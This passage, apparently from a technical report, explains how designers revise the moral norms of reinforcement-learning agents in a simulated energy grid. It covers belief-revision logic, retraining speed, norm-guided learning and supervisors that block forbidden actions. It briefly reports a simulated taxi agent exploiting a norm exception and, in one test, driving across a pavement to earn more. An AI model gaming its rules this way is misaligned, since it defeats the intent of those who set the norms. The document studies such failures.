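In one set of Chaput's experiments, learners began with only the affordability judge, and the other three were added at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. When the system averaged the scores, affordability fell from the whole reward to a quarter of it. Because the thesis measures success by reward, its results do not show whether the agents kept costs down as affordability counted for less.

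### What logic says about minimal change

Designers generally want to change no more than they have to. The best-known formal account of minimal change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a set K, which includes everything that follows from those beliefs. Three operations change the set:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from it.
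- *Contraction*, K − p, gives up enough beliefs that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the set consistent, provided that p does not contradict itself.

Revision combines the other two operations. It first gives up whatever implies the opposite of p, and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K − not-p) + p

Contraction is the difficult operation, because a deleted rule may still follow from the rules that remain. Suppose the rules state that homes with medical equipment may take a larger share, and that ventilators and dialysis machines are medical equipment. Residents then decide that a ventilator should no longer entitle a home to more. Deleting the sentence "homes with ventilators may take a larger share" is not enough. The designers must also give up either the priority for medical equipment or the classification of ventilators. Logic alone does not determine which, so AGM relies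 on a ranking of how firmly people hold each belief. Here, reclassifying ventilators is the smaller change, because it leaves the priority for dialysis intact.

AGM fits norms less well than beliefs. One of its principles, recovery, requires that giving up a statement and then adding it back restores everything lost with it. Suppose the designers delete the priority for medical equipment and later restore a larger share for homes with ventilators. That change does not give homes with dialysis machines their priority back. Under AGM it would, but only because the contracted set would still contain "if homes with ventilators may take more, so may homes with dialysis machines", a rule that nobody wrote and that residents might reject.

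Conflict is also less of a problem among rules than among beliefs. Someone who believes that every home over the limit is at fault has to give up that belief on learning of one that is not. The designers who added the medical exception kept both cons, which still apply to everyone else. They reversed a verdict by adding one argument and deleting nothing, whereas expansion in AGM never removes a conclusion.

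It is also unclear which kind of change designers should minimise. The hoarding con adds only one argument to the graph, but it changes the score of every home that consumes too much. The number of scores that change affects a learner more than the amount of text that changes.

Researchers have tried to adapt the AGM approach. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes work by Boella and colleagues that examines which principles for adding conditional norms are consistent with one another in different logics. But it points out that this work assumes someone has already chosen the norm to add.

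### Repeal and annulment

Changing a norm may or may not undo its past effects. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which repeals a rule from that point on, from annulment, which treats the rule as though it had never been in force. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) describes formal versions of both, in which annulment removes all of a norm's effects and abrogation leaves some or all of its earlier effects in place.

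Suppose the grid operator charged a home extra in January for exceeding its equal share, and the designers withdraw the rule behind that charge on 1 March. The January charge stands if they repeal the rule, but the operator owes the home a refund if they annul it.

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, add time to a logic of rules and exceptions because methods for revising beliefs have trouble with these cases. Their logic uses two timelines, one for when each rule applies within a given version of the law and one for how the law changes from version to version. Under the February version, the home owes the charge for January, but under the March version, which follows an annulment, it never owed that charge. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues (2003), in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, also consider conflicts between dated modifications.

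Rotolo (2010) later softened the objection in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*. Base revision, which works on the written rules instead of everything that follows from them, can capture some important aspects of repeal and annulment under certain restrictions. The designers of the neighbourhood probably don't need a special logic for this, because dated copies of the rules and a log of what each home did would let them work out any past score under any version of the rules.

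Whether to repeal or annul a rule depends on why it is changing. If residents have changed their minds, repeal is usually appropriate, because the rule reflected what they accepted at the time. If the rule was a mistake from the start, the homes it penalised have a good claim to annulment. Designers should be much more reluctant to add a penalty retroactively, since nobody in January could have known that hoarding would become an offence in March.

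Annulling a rule is harder with a learning agent than with a bill. The operator can refund a charge, but the agent's Q-values will still reflect January's penalties until the agent learns from corrected scores.

A new rule can also take effect while an agent is carrying out a plan. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) points out that a sequence of actions may comply with the norms when it starts and stop complying partway through. For example, an agent might fill its battery at noon to prepare for the evening, and a rule against hoarding might take effect at three. The designers could start the rule at midnight instead, or exempt energy that homes had already stored.

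### Revising norms from recorded behaviour

Records of how the agents behave can help designers find the edit that would produce the behaviour they want, which they cannot determine from logic or law. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, developed a method that keeps a norm but changes the fine for breaking it. They tested it on a simulated ring road with a speed limit, aiming for short trips and few halted cars.

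Their system uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. As the cars drive, the network learns how often they meet the aims when they obey the limit and when they break it, in light or heavy traffic and with or without an obstacle. A higher fine should help if obeying the limit makes the cars more likely to meet the aims, and should do harm if obeying makes them less likely to.

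The system also has information on how much each type of driver would pay to speed. In one example, 60% of drivers would pay up to 2, 30% up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 1 leaves 90% of them with a reason to speed, and a fine of 4 leaves none. Two strategies that used this information settled on a fine faster than those that did not. The same researchers returned to the problem in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020).

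Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped the assumption that the system knows the drivers' preferences and revised the norms themselves. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a prohibited state, and a deadline when it expires. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. Their method, DDNR, works as follows:

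1. The system records each vehicle's journey, including its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. A person or program labels each journey as good or bad. In the experiments, a good journey took less than 450 seconds and kept carbon dioxide emissions below 100 grams per second.
3. DDNR generates possible revisions by making the condition, the prohibited state or the deadline more or less specific, using facts from the recorded journeys.
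4. It chooses the version with the highest accuracy, which is the share of journeys that are either good and permitted or bad and prohibited.

A weakened norm prohibits only some of the journeys that the original prohibited. A strengthened norm prohibits all of those journeys and possibly more. An altered norm can permit some journeys that the original prohibited and prohibit some that it permitted.

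Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. Three-quarters of the drivers obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. The table compares DDNR's choice with a random choice from the same possible revisions. The original norms averaged 54% accuracy.

| Type of revision | Random choice | DDNR's choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
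| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

Choosing well among alternatives therefore mattered more than generating them. Strengthening norms helped far more than weakening them because most of the original norms were too lax, and about 93% of journeys complied with them. A norm that people had designed carefully would leave less room for improvement.

When the researchers held back a quarter of the journeys for testing, the altered norms were also 78% accurate on those, but on journeys recorded with no norm in force they were only 59% accurate, compared with 50% for the original norms. This is a serious limitation for norm revision, because drivers behave differently under different rules. The experiments also don't show whether traffic improves once a norm is in force, because they only measure how well the norm sorts recorded journeys. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave repeated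 revision with fresh data to future work.

In the neighbourhood, a record could cover one home's conduct during one shortage, and residents could label it acceptable or unacceptable. DDNR would treat their labels as correct, so it could find a rule that fits their judgments but could not be used to check whether those judgments were fair. Accuracy also gives every home equal weight, so if three of 80 homes have a ventilator, a rule that is wrong about only those three is still 96% accurate. The method allows other measures, and designers would need one that gives much more weight to errors that cut off a ventilator.

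DDNR might also miss the right exception. It cannot express "not", so the designers would have to record "has no medical equipment" as a separate fact before DDNR could limit a rule to homes without such equipment. In the experiments, DDNR considered only the eight nearest values for each kind of fact, to save time. Starting from a limit of 10 km/h, it might try nothing above 24 km/h, even if the best limit were 30 km/h.

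Alcaraz's more recent algorithm, ARIA, can also find exceptions, but it builds its graph from scratch, whereas DDNR starts from the existing norm. Running ARIA again could therefore delete an exception that residents had agreed on because few recorded decisions involved it.

The traffic experiments also show why designers should check their revisions together. Dell'Anna and colleagues ran another 100 simulations with two norms, one on speed and one on distance, and compared choosing each revision separately with choosing the best pair. On average, one norm was right and the other wrong about 326 of the 1,500 journeys after separate revision, but only 126 after joint revision. Joint revision also left more good journeys free of any violation, 695 against 641. However, neither norm prohibited 355 bad journeys after joint revision, compared with 207 after separate revision.

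### Separate graphs or one graph with ranked values

The main alternative to AJAR's separate graphs is a value-based argumentation framework, which puts all the arguments in one graph, labels each with a value and ranks the values. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's value.

Separate graphs leave designers with far fewer possible attacks to check when they add a value. Suppose there are four values with four arguments each, and the designers add a fifth value with four arguments. If its graph is separate, they have 12 possible attacks to consider, since each new argument could attack the other three new ones. In a joint graph, each new argument could also attack or be attacked by any of the 16 existing ones, which makes 140 possible attacks. Removing a value is also easier with separate graphs because no argument elsewhere depends on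 it, so they suit a community that gains and loses concerns over time.

The disadvantage is that an argument about one value cannot defeat an argument about another. The medical exception removes the equity judge's objection to high consumption, but the sustainability judge may still penalise the home for buying power from the national grid, and the affordability judge for the cost. The designers have to add the exception to all three graphs. If they miss one graph, the home's agent will still lose reward for keeping the ventilator running.

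In a joint graph, a single argument about medical need could attack all of those objections. Residents could also change many outcomes at once by changing the ranking, for example by putting security of supply above inclusiveness. But this may protect more than they intend, such as "kept the sauna warm" if that also counts as security of supply. An exception for medical equipment is safer if that is all they want to protect.

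According to the thesis, joint graphs are better for making decisions, because designers have to consider how values interact, and separate graphs are better for judging. This distinction is less clear when the judgments train an agent to decide, because the interactions between values still have to be resolved. With separate graphs, the aggregation function determines how they are resolved, often without anyone having discussed a particular conflict.

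The thesis also suggests adding a "meta-judge" that combines the other judges' results using ethical principles. Designers could then keep the separate graphs and set priorities between values in one place. The proposal is untested, and the meta-judge would need the reasons for a home's bad score as well as the score itself, since a low sustainability score could come from running either a ventilator or a sauna.

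### Recording each revision

After a few years, nobody will remember why the graph contains a particular argument. Designers should therefore keep a record of every revision, with the old and new versions of the rule. For the medical exception, it might read:

- **Reason:** Residents agreed that homes should not lose reward for power that medical equipment needs.
- **Author:** The grid's designers drafted the change, a nurse checked the list of equipment, and the residents' meeting approved it.
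- **Date:** Adopted on 1 March and in force from 15 March. Earlier scores stand.
- **Expected effect:** A home with medical equipment that consumes 25% above average, with no pros, goes from 0 to 0.5 on equity. Scores for homes without such equipment do not change.

Later designers can use the reason to decide whether the exception is still needed, for instance if every ventilator comes with a week-long battery. They can ask the author when a new machine is not on the list. They need both dates to tell which version applied during a particular shortage, and whether the change was a repeal or an annulment.

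Designers should state the expected effect in numbers, so that someone can check it before release and again after the first shortage. If a home without medical equipment gets a different equity score for the same conduct in the same conditions, the designers have made an unintended change.

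## Retraining the learner on the revised rules

Once the medical exception is in the graph, the judging agents apply it at the next step, but the learners' Q-values still reflect the old rewards. Those values can change only if the learners are still learning, and many systems stop learning once they are deployed. Chaput and colleagues designed their learners to keep learning indefinitely. How soon such a learner changes its behaviour depends heavily on whether the revision lowers the reward for its usual action or raises the reward for another.

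### How quickly estimates follow a new reward

With a learning rate of 0.1 and no future rewards, each trial of an action closes a tenth of the gap between its estimated reward and its new reward. Suppose drawing full power in an evening shortage has always earned 1.0, and the next best action, drawing half power, has an estimate of 0.5. A revision cuts the reward for full power to 0.2. The learner keeps drawing full power at first because that estimate is still the highest, but each trial lowers it, first to 0.92 and then to 0.85. The estimate is 0.51 after nine trials and 0.48 after ten, so the learner switches to half power.

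Now suppose the revision leaves the reward for the usual action unchanged, with an estimate of 0.6, but raises the reward for another action to 0.9. The learner's estimate for that other action is still 0.5. Three trials would raise it to 0.61, but the learner has no information that the reward has changed, so it tries the action only by chance. If it explores on 5% of its visits to this situation, choosing at random among ten actions, it tries this one about once in 200 visits. Three trials therefore take about 600 visits.

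If the situation comes up once a day, the learner responds to the prohibition in under two weeks and to the permission in about 20 months. The 600 visits are an average, and about 42% of learners would still not have tried the action three times by then. It would take about 1,260 visits for 95% to have done so.

The medical exception is a permission that, with four judges, adds only 0.125 to the reward of a home that draws extra power for a ventilator. If this raises the reward for drawing the power from 0.5 to 0.625, and holding back earns 0.6, the home's agent must try drawing the power 16 times before it prefers to do so. At one try in every 200 visits, that takes 3,200 visits, or nearly nine years of daily shortages.

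Designers can speed up retraining by raising the learning rate. At a rate of 0.6, the prohibition in the example takes two updates and the first permission takes one trial, but a single unusual reward then moves an estimate more than halfway toward it. Designers can also raise the exploration rate for a while after a revision, but the agent then takes more bad actions in every situation, including those the revision does not affect.

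Designers can target the change more precisely by manually raising the learner's estimate for the newly permitted action, say to 1.0. The learner then tries the action at the next opportunity and keeps choosing it if the rewards are good. If the designers were wrong and the action earns only 0.3, its estimate falls below 0.6 after nine trials. Nine mistakes may be acceptable when the action draws slightly more power from the grid, but not when it could cut off a ventilator, so the trials should take place in a simulation.

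Future rewards slow adaptation further. If the revised rules reward giving energy away in the evening, charging the battery at noon also becomes more valuable, but the learner raises its noon estimates only after its evening estimates have risen. The other homes are adapting at the same time. If they stop drawing full power, shortages become milder, and part of what each learner has just learned about shortages becomes outdated.

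### How Q-SOM and Q-DSOM group situations and actions

A table of Q-values needs a row for every situation, but a household's observations are continuous, so it almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Learning behaviours*, another chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes two algorithms that therefore group similar situations and similar actions. Both extend a design that Smith published in 2002.

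Q-SOM does the grouping with self-organising maps. Such a map is a grid of units, each with a prototype, a list of numbers that represents one region of the data. When a new observation arrives, the map finds the unit with the nearest prototype and moves that prototype towards the observation. It also moves the prototypes of neighbouring units, but less. Q-SOM has a 12-by-12 map for situations and a 3-by-3 map for actions, so its table has 144 rows and 9 columns, or 1,296 estimates. At each step, it works as follows:

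1. The learner finds the situation unit closest to its eleven observations and looks up that row of the table.
2. It draws one of the nine action units at random, favouring those with higher estimates.
3. It takes the six quantities in that unit's prototype, adds some random noise to them and carries out the result.
4. It compares the reward, plus the value of the situation it has reached, with its estimate for the prototype. If the noisy version did better, it moves the prototype towards it.
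5. It updates the estimate for this situation and action and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. It then moves the situation map towards what it observed.

Because of the last step, what the learner learns about a new rule at six in the evening partly carries over to seven. This makes a general rule easier to learn but a narrow exception harder. The 144 units must cover a whole year of conditions, so a shortage in which the exception applies may share a unit with one in which it does not.

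People who use self-organising maps usually lower the learning rate over time so that the map settles, but this makes late changes very slow. At a rate of 0.1, a prototype covers half the distance to a new target in seven updates, but at 0.001 it takes 693. Designers also commonly reduce exploration over time. Q-SOM makes its random draw with the Boltzmann rule, which in its standard form gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ means more exploration.

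Suppose the usual action has an estimate of 0.6, a newly permitted one has 0.5, and the other seven have 0.3. At Q-SOM's temperature of 0.4, the learner picks the permitted action about 15% of the time, so three trials take around 20 visits. If the temperature had decayed to 0.02, three trials would take about 450 visits. Chaput therefore keeps all these settings constant. As a result, the learner never settles on one action, and in this example it chooses its best action only about 20% of the time.

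Q-DSOM uses dynamic self-organising maps, which replace the declining rate with one that depends on how badly the map fits:

Ordinary map: change in W = α(t) · θ · (D − W)

Dynamic map: change in W = α · ‖D − W‖ · h · (D − W)

Here W is the prototype and D is the new data point. The factors θ and h are largest for the winning unit and shrink with distance from it on the grid. In the ordinary map, α(t) usually declines with time t, whereas the dynamic map keeps α fixed and adds the factor ‖D − W‖, the distance between the data point and the prototype. If the data move twice as far from the winning prototype, the correction to that prototype is four times as large, regardless of the map's age.

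A new rule affects these maps only indirectly. It changes the rewards, which alter the table and the action map. The situation map changes only if the homes start to observe different conditions, for example because everyone consumes less.

Old estimates can also delay changes to the action map. Suppose an action used to earn 1.0 and now earns 0.2, and a noisy version of it earns 0.4. The noisy version is better, but the learner compares 0.4 with its old estimate of 1.0 and leaves the prototype where it is. At Q-SOM's learning rate of 0.6, two updates at the new reward bring the estimate down to 0.33, after which 0.4 counts as an improvement. All 144 situation units share the nine action prototypes, so moving a prototype to suit the new rule in a shortage also changes what the learner does on ordinary days.

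### Experiments with changing rewards

*Learning behaviours* compares Q-SOM and Q-DSOM with two standard algorithms based on deep neural networks. DDPG gives each agent one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are. MADDPG replaces the second network with a shared one that receives every agent's observations, actions and rewards during training.

In this comparison, the rewards came from mathematical formulas instead of judging agents. One reward measured only over-consumption until step 2,000, then the average of over-consumption and equality of comfort. A second reward made the same change and then added the household's own comfort at step 6,000. Each score is the average reward per step for the whole neighbourhood, over ten runs. The demand figures either repeat an average day or follow a full year.

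| Demand | Learners | Changes | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average day | 26 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Average day | 26 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average day | 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Average day | 100 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Full year | 26 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Full year | 26 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
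| Full year | 100 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Full year | 100 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Q-SOM has the highest score in every row, and its lead over both deep learners is always statistically significant. This does not yet show that it adapts better, because an algorithm can score badly here for reasons unrelated to change, as MADDPG clearly does. With the average day and 26 learners, MADDPG scored only 0.56 on the equality reward alone, which never changed, while the other three algorithms scored 0.99 or more.

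In the same setting, DDPG scored almost as well as Q-SOM on over-consumption alone (0.87 against 0.88) and on equality alone (0.99 against 1.00). When the reward changed from over-consumption to the average of the two, DDPG fell behind by 0.11, which suggests that the change itself caused trouble. In the full-year setting with 26 learners, however, DDPG already trailed by 0.19 on over-consumption alone. The chapter includes no runs in which the learners had the combined reward from the start, so one can't fully separate the effect of changing the reward from the difficulty of the combined reward.

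Q-DSOM's lower scores are surprising, since its maps are the ones designed for sudden change. This may be because a new reward formula barely changes the range of situations, so the dynamic map has little to adjust to. Q-DSOM might do better when that range does change, for example when many homes install electric heating.

Chaput also chose each algorithm's settings by testing them on the reward with two changes. All four algorithms were tuned this way, so it does not obviously favour one of them. But designers of a real system have to fix the settings before they know what the next revision will be, so their settings may not work as well.

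*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* repeats the test with judging agents, using groups of 26 and about 100 learners, with ten runs per scenario. The incremental scenario starts with only the affordability judge and adds sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at 4,000 and security of supply at 6,000. The decremental scenario starts with all four judges and removes those three in the same order at the same steps.

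With the argument-based judges, scores stayed above 0.9 in both of these scenarios too. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most of these experiments, the reverse of the result with formulas. Scores varied more with the logic-based judges. Learners judged only on affordability or only on security of supply scored nearly 1, while those judged only on inclusiveness scored about 0.5. The number of learners made no significant difference.

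High scores after a change are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem, because each step's reward includes only the judges active at that step. At the end of the decremental scenario, the reward depends only on affordability, which is easy to learn and which the learner has trained on since the first step, so it might score well without adapting at all. The fair comparison is with learners that had only the affordability judge throughout or, for the incremental scenario, all four judges throughout.

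Chaput ran both comparisons with the logic-based judges. The runs with the argument-based judges included some with all four throughout but none with affordability alone. The chapter reports a test of whether community size made a difference, but no test of whether learners that went through changes ended up behind those that did not.

The scores also show little about how quickly the learners adapted. After the last change, 4,000 of the 10,000 steps remain, or about 167 days if each step is an hour. A learner that adapted in a day and one that took four months could finish with the same reward. The chapter describes the score as the average reward at the end of the simulation, but also as the same measure as before, which averaged every step. If it averages every step, only 40% of the steps counted in an incremental run's score come from the period with all four judges. Plotting each judge's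 score separately around every change would show how long the learners took to adapt and whether they gave up affordability to satisfy the new judges.

### Loss of plasticity and forgetting in deep networks

DDPG and MADDPG store what they learn in the weights of neural networks, and a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. Training under the old rules may make that sum negative in every situation the household encounters, so that small changes to the unit's weights have no effect on its output. Because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, it stops changing this unit's weights, and the network has one fewer unit to represent a new rule.

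Very large weights cause similar trouble, because a correction of normal size barely changes them. A new network with small random weights starts without these problems, so it can sometimes overtake an old network trained on the same revised rules. Designers can also occasionally reset a few of the least useful units, which restores some capacity while keeping the rest of the network.

Forgetting is a different problem, in which new learning overwrites behaviour that should have stayed the same. For example, a very small network might use one weight, 0.8, to estimate the worth of drawing full power both in shortages and on ordinary evenings. A revision cuts the reward in shortages to 0.2. If the network then trains only on shortages, the weight falls to 0.2, which also lowers the estimate for ordinary evenings even though their reward hasn't changed. A table with a separate entry for each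 situation would have kept the 0.8 for ordinary evenings. Real networks have many more weights and can learn to distinguish the two situations, but only if their training data include both. Designers who retrain a network on winter shortages should therefore include summer days in the training data.

Neither problem is an established explanation for DDPG's results. The energy experiments did not measure either effect, and they involved at most two changes, whereas loss of plasticity tends to build up over many. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents were still training on old rewards. Deep learners of this kind usually store past experiences, each with the reward received at the time, and train on random samples of them. MADDPG's memory could hold 50,000 experiences. If every step adds one, a run of 10,000 steps never fills it, so nothing is discarded. After a change at step 2,000,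 half the stored experiences at step 4,000 still carry rewards from the old formula, and a fifth do at the end of the run.

Explicit rules offer a good solution to this problem. If the memory also contains everything the judges need to evaluate each step, designers can run the revised judges over it and replace the old rewards. The learner can then train on the corrected records before it takes any new action. This is particularly useful for new permissions, because the memory may contain a few steps where the agent tried the newly permitted action by chance, and the learner can train on those repeatedly. It cannot learn this way about actions that no agent ever took, and the records reflect how the neighbours behaved under the old rules.

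### Learning task success and compliance separately

A learner with a single reward combines the effects of its task and its rules in one estimate, so it may have to revise the whole estimate when one rule changes. Norm-guided reinforcement learning keeps the two separate. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover during training to determine whether the agent should be punished under the norms in force. The agent learned to avoid violations as a separate objective from its task. Neufeld reports that the method worked with several ways of balancing the two objectives, regardless of the size of the punishment.

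π-NoCCHIO, the 2026 design by Alcaraz that puts avoiding violations first, builds on this work. When the learner has to act, it discards every action that does not have the fewest expected violations, and then takes the remaining action with the highest task reward. In one example, a self-driving taxi wants to pick up a customer in a city street where it may not stop, because there is a car park nearby:

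| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop in the street | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h, and a larger fare would not alter this.

Alcaraz tested the design in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. Training ran for 2 million steps and took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. In the basic version, the trained taxi earned 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. In a version with different rewards, it earned the maximum of 140.5. It did this partly through norm avoidance, by waiting until an exception let it drive fast.

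The training curve in that second version shows that the taxi learned the prohibition before the permission. It soon learned not to pick up a passenger from the road, and its average reward fell. The reward recovered only after further training, when the taxi learned that it could collect a different passenger from a parking spot.

These experiments used a fixed set of norms, so they do not show how the design performs after a revision. But its method of choosing actions implies how the learner would respond to a new prohibition. Suppose designers add one when the learner expects no violations from any action. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.05, a single violation raises the expected number of violations for that action from 0 to 0.05. Because 0.05 is worse than 0, the learner avoids that action in that situation from then on, provided a compliant alternative exists.

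Adapting to the repeal of a prohibition is much harder for the learner. An action that always broke the old norm starts with 1 expected violation, and each trial after the repeal reduces that number by 5%, so it approaches zero without reaching it. Because the learner strictly ranks avoiding violations above task reward, it will reject the permitted action as long as another action has exactly zero expected violations, which can continue indefinitely however much reward the permitted action offers.

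Alcaraz also describes a variant with a tolerance margin, partly to deal with estimates that have not fully settled. With a margin of 0.3, the learner considers any action within 0.3 violations of the best. The repealed prohibition would then wear off after 24 trials, but if the learner explores on 10% of visits and has eight actions, as in the town, those trials take about 1,920 visits. A new prohibition would also need seven violations to take effect instead of one. In one test, with a margin of 1, the taxi drove across the pavement to earn more.

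Deleting the repealed norm's share of the expected violations would be better, but the basic version of π-NoCCHIO doesn't allow this because it adds the violations of all norms together. If an action has 0.7 expected violations, nobody can tell how much comes from the repealed norm. Alcaraz mentions that each norm could have its own signal. If each norm also had its own table, designers could delete one table and keep the rest, or give some norms priority over others.

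Even then, the task estimates may become wrong. Suppose a household charges its battery at noon because it can sell the energy in the evening, and a new norm forbids selling in a shortage. Charging is now less useful, even though the norm does not restrict it. If the learner bases its task estimates on the assumption that it will obey the norms later, it has to relearn the value of charging. If it assumes instead that it will take the most profitable action later, the estimates stay the same but include money that the household will never earn. Separating the two objectives therefore saves the most relearning when actions have few long-term consequences.

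Alcaraz trained one version of the taxi to accept manual changes to a norm's status. The taxi's observations include a label for each norm that can be changed this way. The label can force the norm on, switch it off or leave it to the judge. During training, the system forced the speeding norm on with a probability of 10%, and the taxi learned to obey it even when an exception would otherwise have applied. After training, an operator can set the label without retraining the taxi, but only for norms and settings it has practised. Alcaraz states that changing a norm's content or adding a new norm after training is not feasible.

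The labels also multiply the number of situations. Three norms with three settings each give 27 combinations, and ten such norms give 59,049. Designers should therefore reserve labels for norms they expect to suspend and restore.

Sagar's *Patronus* trains a neural network that plays text adventure games to estimate only the game reward. The system accounts for morality only when it chooses an action, by subtracting from this estimate a penalty equal to ten times a weighted sum of the action's moral faults minus its merits. The five weights are for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

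Suppose a harmful action has a game value of 5 and a harmless alternative has a value of 2. With a weight of 0.2 on care, the harmful action's value falls to 3, and the learner still chooses it. If someone raises the weight to 0.4, its value falls to 1, and the learner chooses the harmless action at the next decision. The learner doesn't need to relearn the penalty, but its estimates of game value still come from experience gathered under the old weights. The penalty also applies only to the next action, so it doesn't discourage a harmless action that leads to a harmful one.

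Across five games, agents with equal weights completed 6.29% of the game on average, compared with 6.55% for agents with no moral penalty. They accumulated 0.03 moral faults per 1% completed, while the agents with no penalty accumulated 0.09. A language model labelled the faults and merits, and when Sagar checked 150 of its judgments, 19% were completely wrong. Sagar trained a separate agent for each set of weights and did not report changing the weights partway through, so the immediate response in the example is inferred from the formula, not observed in an experiment.

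### Choosing between continued training and a fresh start

For a small revision to the rules, continuing to train the existing learner is the sensible default because it preserves whatever the revision does not affect, such as how fast a battery charges or when the school uses most power. If the medical exception changes 5% of Q-SOM's 1,296 estimates, the learner has to update about 65 and can keep more than 1,200. Starting from scratch would make it learn all 1,296 again.

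Restarting from scratch becomes a better option when a revision changes most of the rewards, because the old estimates then mislead the learner more often than they help. It also suits a deep network that has taken longer to recover after each successive revision, which is a sign of lost plasticity.

Designers may also have to rebuild part of the learner when a rule depends on something it cannot observe. A home's own agent doesn't need to observe the home's ventilator, since the equipment is always there and the exception shapes all the agent's rewards, but the neighbours' agents must observe when that home is short of power to give way to it. Each situation prototype then needs a twelfth number. Designers could add it to the existing map and keep the other eleven, but the learner would still have to distinguish situations it used to treat as the same.

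Designers can also combine the two approaches. Because the rules are explicit, they can score recorded actions under both versions to find where the rewards differ. They can then reset only the estimates for those situations and actions, and retrain. Estimates for earlier actions that lead to those situations will take longer to adjust, so the retraining should cover whole days instead of isolated shortages.

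None of the experiments by Chaput, Alcaraz or Sagar compares continued training with a fresh start after a revision. The closest comparison is with the runs that used all four judges throughout, but those learners trained with the full set for 10,000 steps, while the learners in the incremental scenario had 4,000. A fair test would train a new learner with all four judges for the same 4,000 steps.

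Designers can run this test in a simulation for each revision. They train several copies of the existing learner and several new learners on the revised rules for the same number of steps, and leave a few old copies unchanged to show how much the training contributed. They should compare the scores for each value as well as the total, and count how often each learner cut off a home with a ventilator during training. Meanwhile, the old policy still controls the real homes, so the designers need another way to stop it from breaking the new rule until a retrained learner is ready.

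## Correcting a deployed agent without retraining it

Retraining takes time, and the next shortage may come before it is finished. Until then, designers can leave the learned policy as it is and block actions that break the new rules, change how much each moral value counts when the agent chooses, or let people correct individual decisions and have the agent reuse the corrections. Some language models can follow new rules as soon as someone edits the text, but this won't work for the neighbourhood's agents because they don't take written rules as input.

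### Blocking actions with a normative supervisor

A normative supervisor checks a trained agent's possible actions against the current rules at every step and removes any that break them. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), attached one to an agent that played a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, whose norms forbid eating ghosts. Their supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and prohibitions in which rules can have exceptions.

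Suppose the residents adopt a rule that nobody may draw more than half power while a neighbour's ventilator is short of electricity. In the procedure that Neufeld describes, the supervisor would apply it like this:

1. It translates the state into facts, such as "there is a shortage" and "the neighbour's ventilator has no backup".
2. It translates the current norms into logical rules. Some define terms, for example "a ventilator without backup counts as an urgent medical need". Others regulate conduct, such as "do not draw more than half power during an urgent medical need nearby".
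3. It adds constraints which state that the agent cannot take two actions at once.
4. A theorem prover works out which actions comply.
5. The supervisor removes the rest, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

| Action | Agent's estimate | Complies? |
|---|---:|---|
| Draw full power | 0.9 | No |
| Draw half power | 0.6 | Yes |
| Draw nothing | 0.3 | Yes |

The agent draws half power, although its policy still favours full power. If the residents withdraw the rule, the agent will go back to full power at the next shortage. Designers could also connect the supervisor to information that the agent lacks, such as a list of homes with ventilators, without adding to the agent's observations.

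Other designs need retraining whenever someone updates a norm. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes one such design, "normative restraining bolts", which penalise an agent for violating norms while it trains.

However, a supervisor can only remove options. The medical exception allows a home with a ventilator to draw extra power, but if the home's agent has learned to hold back, it will keep holding back. Designers can get around this by turning the permission into an obligation. If the rule requires the home to draw what its ventilator needs, the supervisor can remove every action that draws less.

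When the supervisor steps in also matters. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz's 2025 master's thesis, distinguishes filters that remove actions before the agent chooses from filters that check its choice afterwards. A filter that checks afterwards may replace a forbidden choice with a fixed default. If the default is to draw nothing, the home in the example gets no power, although the rule would have allowed it half. The agent can avoid this by giving the filter a ranked list of actions instead of a single choice. With Q-SOM, the filter should also check the final quantities, because the learner adds random noise to its actions, and the noise could push an approved action over the limit.

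### When every action breaks a rule

Sometimes the supervisor would have to remove every action. For these cases, Neufeld describes a "lesser evil" component that scores actions by how much of the normative system they violate and recommends those that violate it least.

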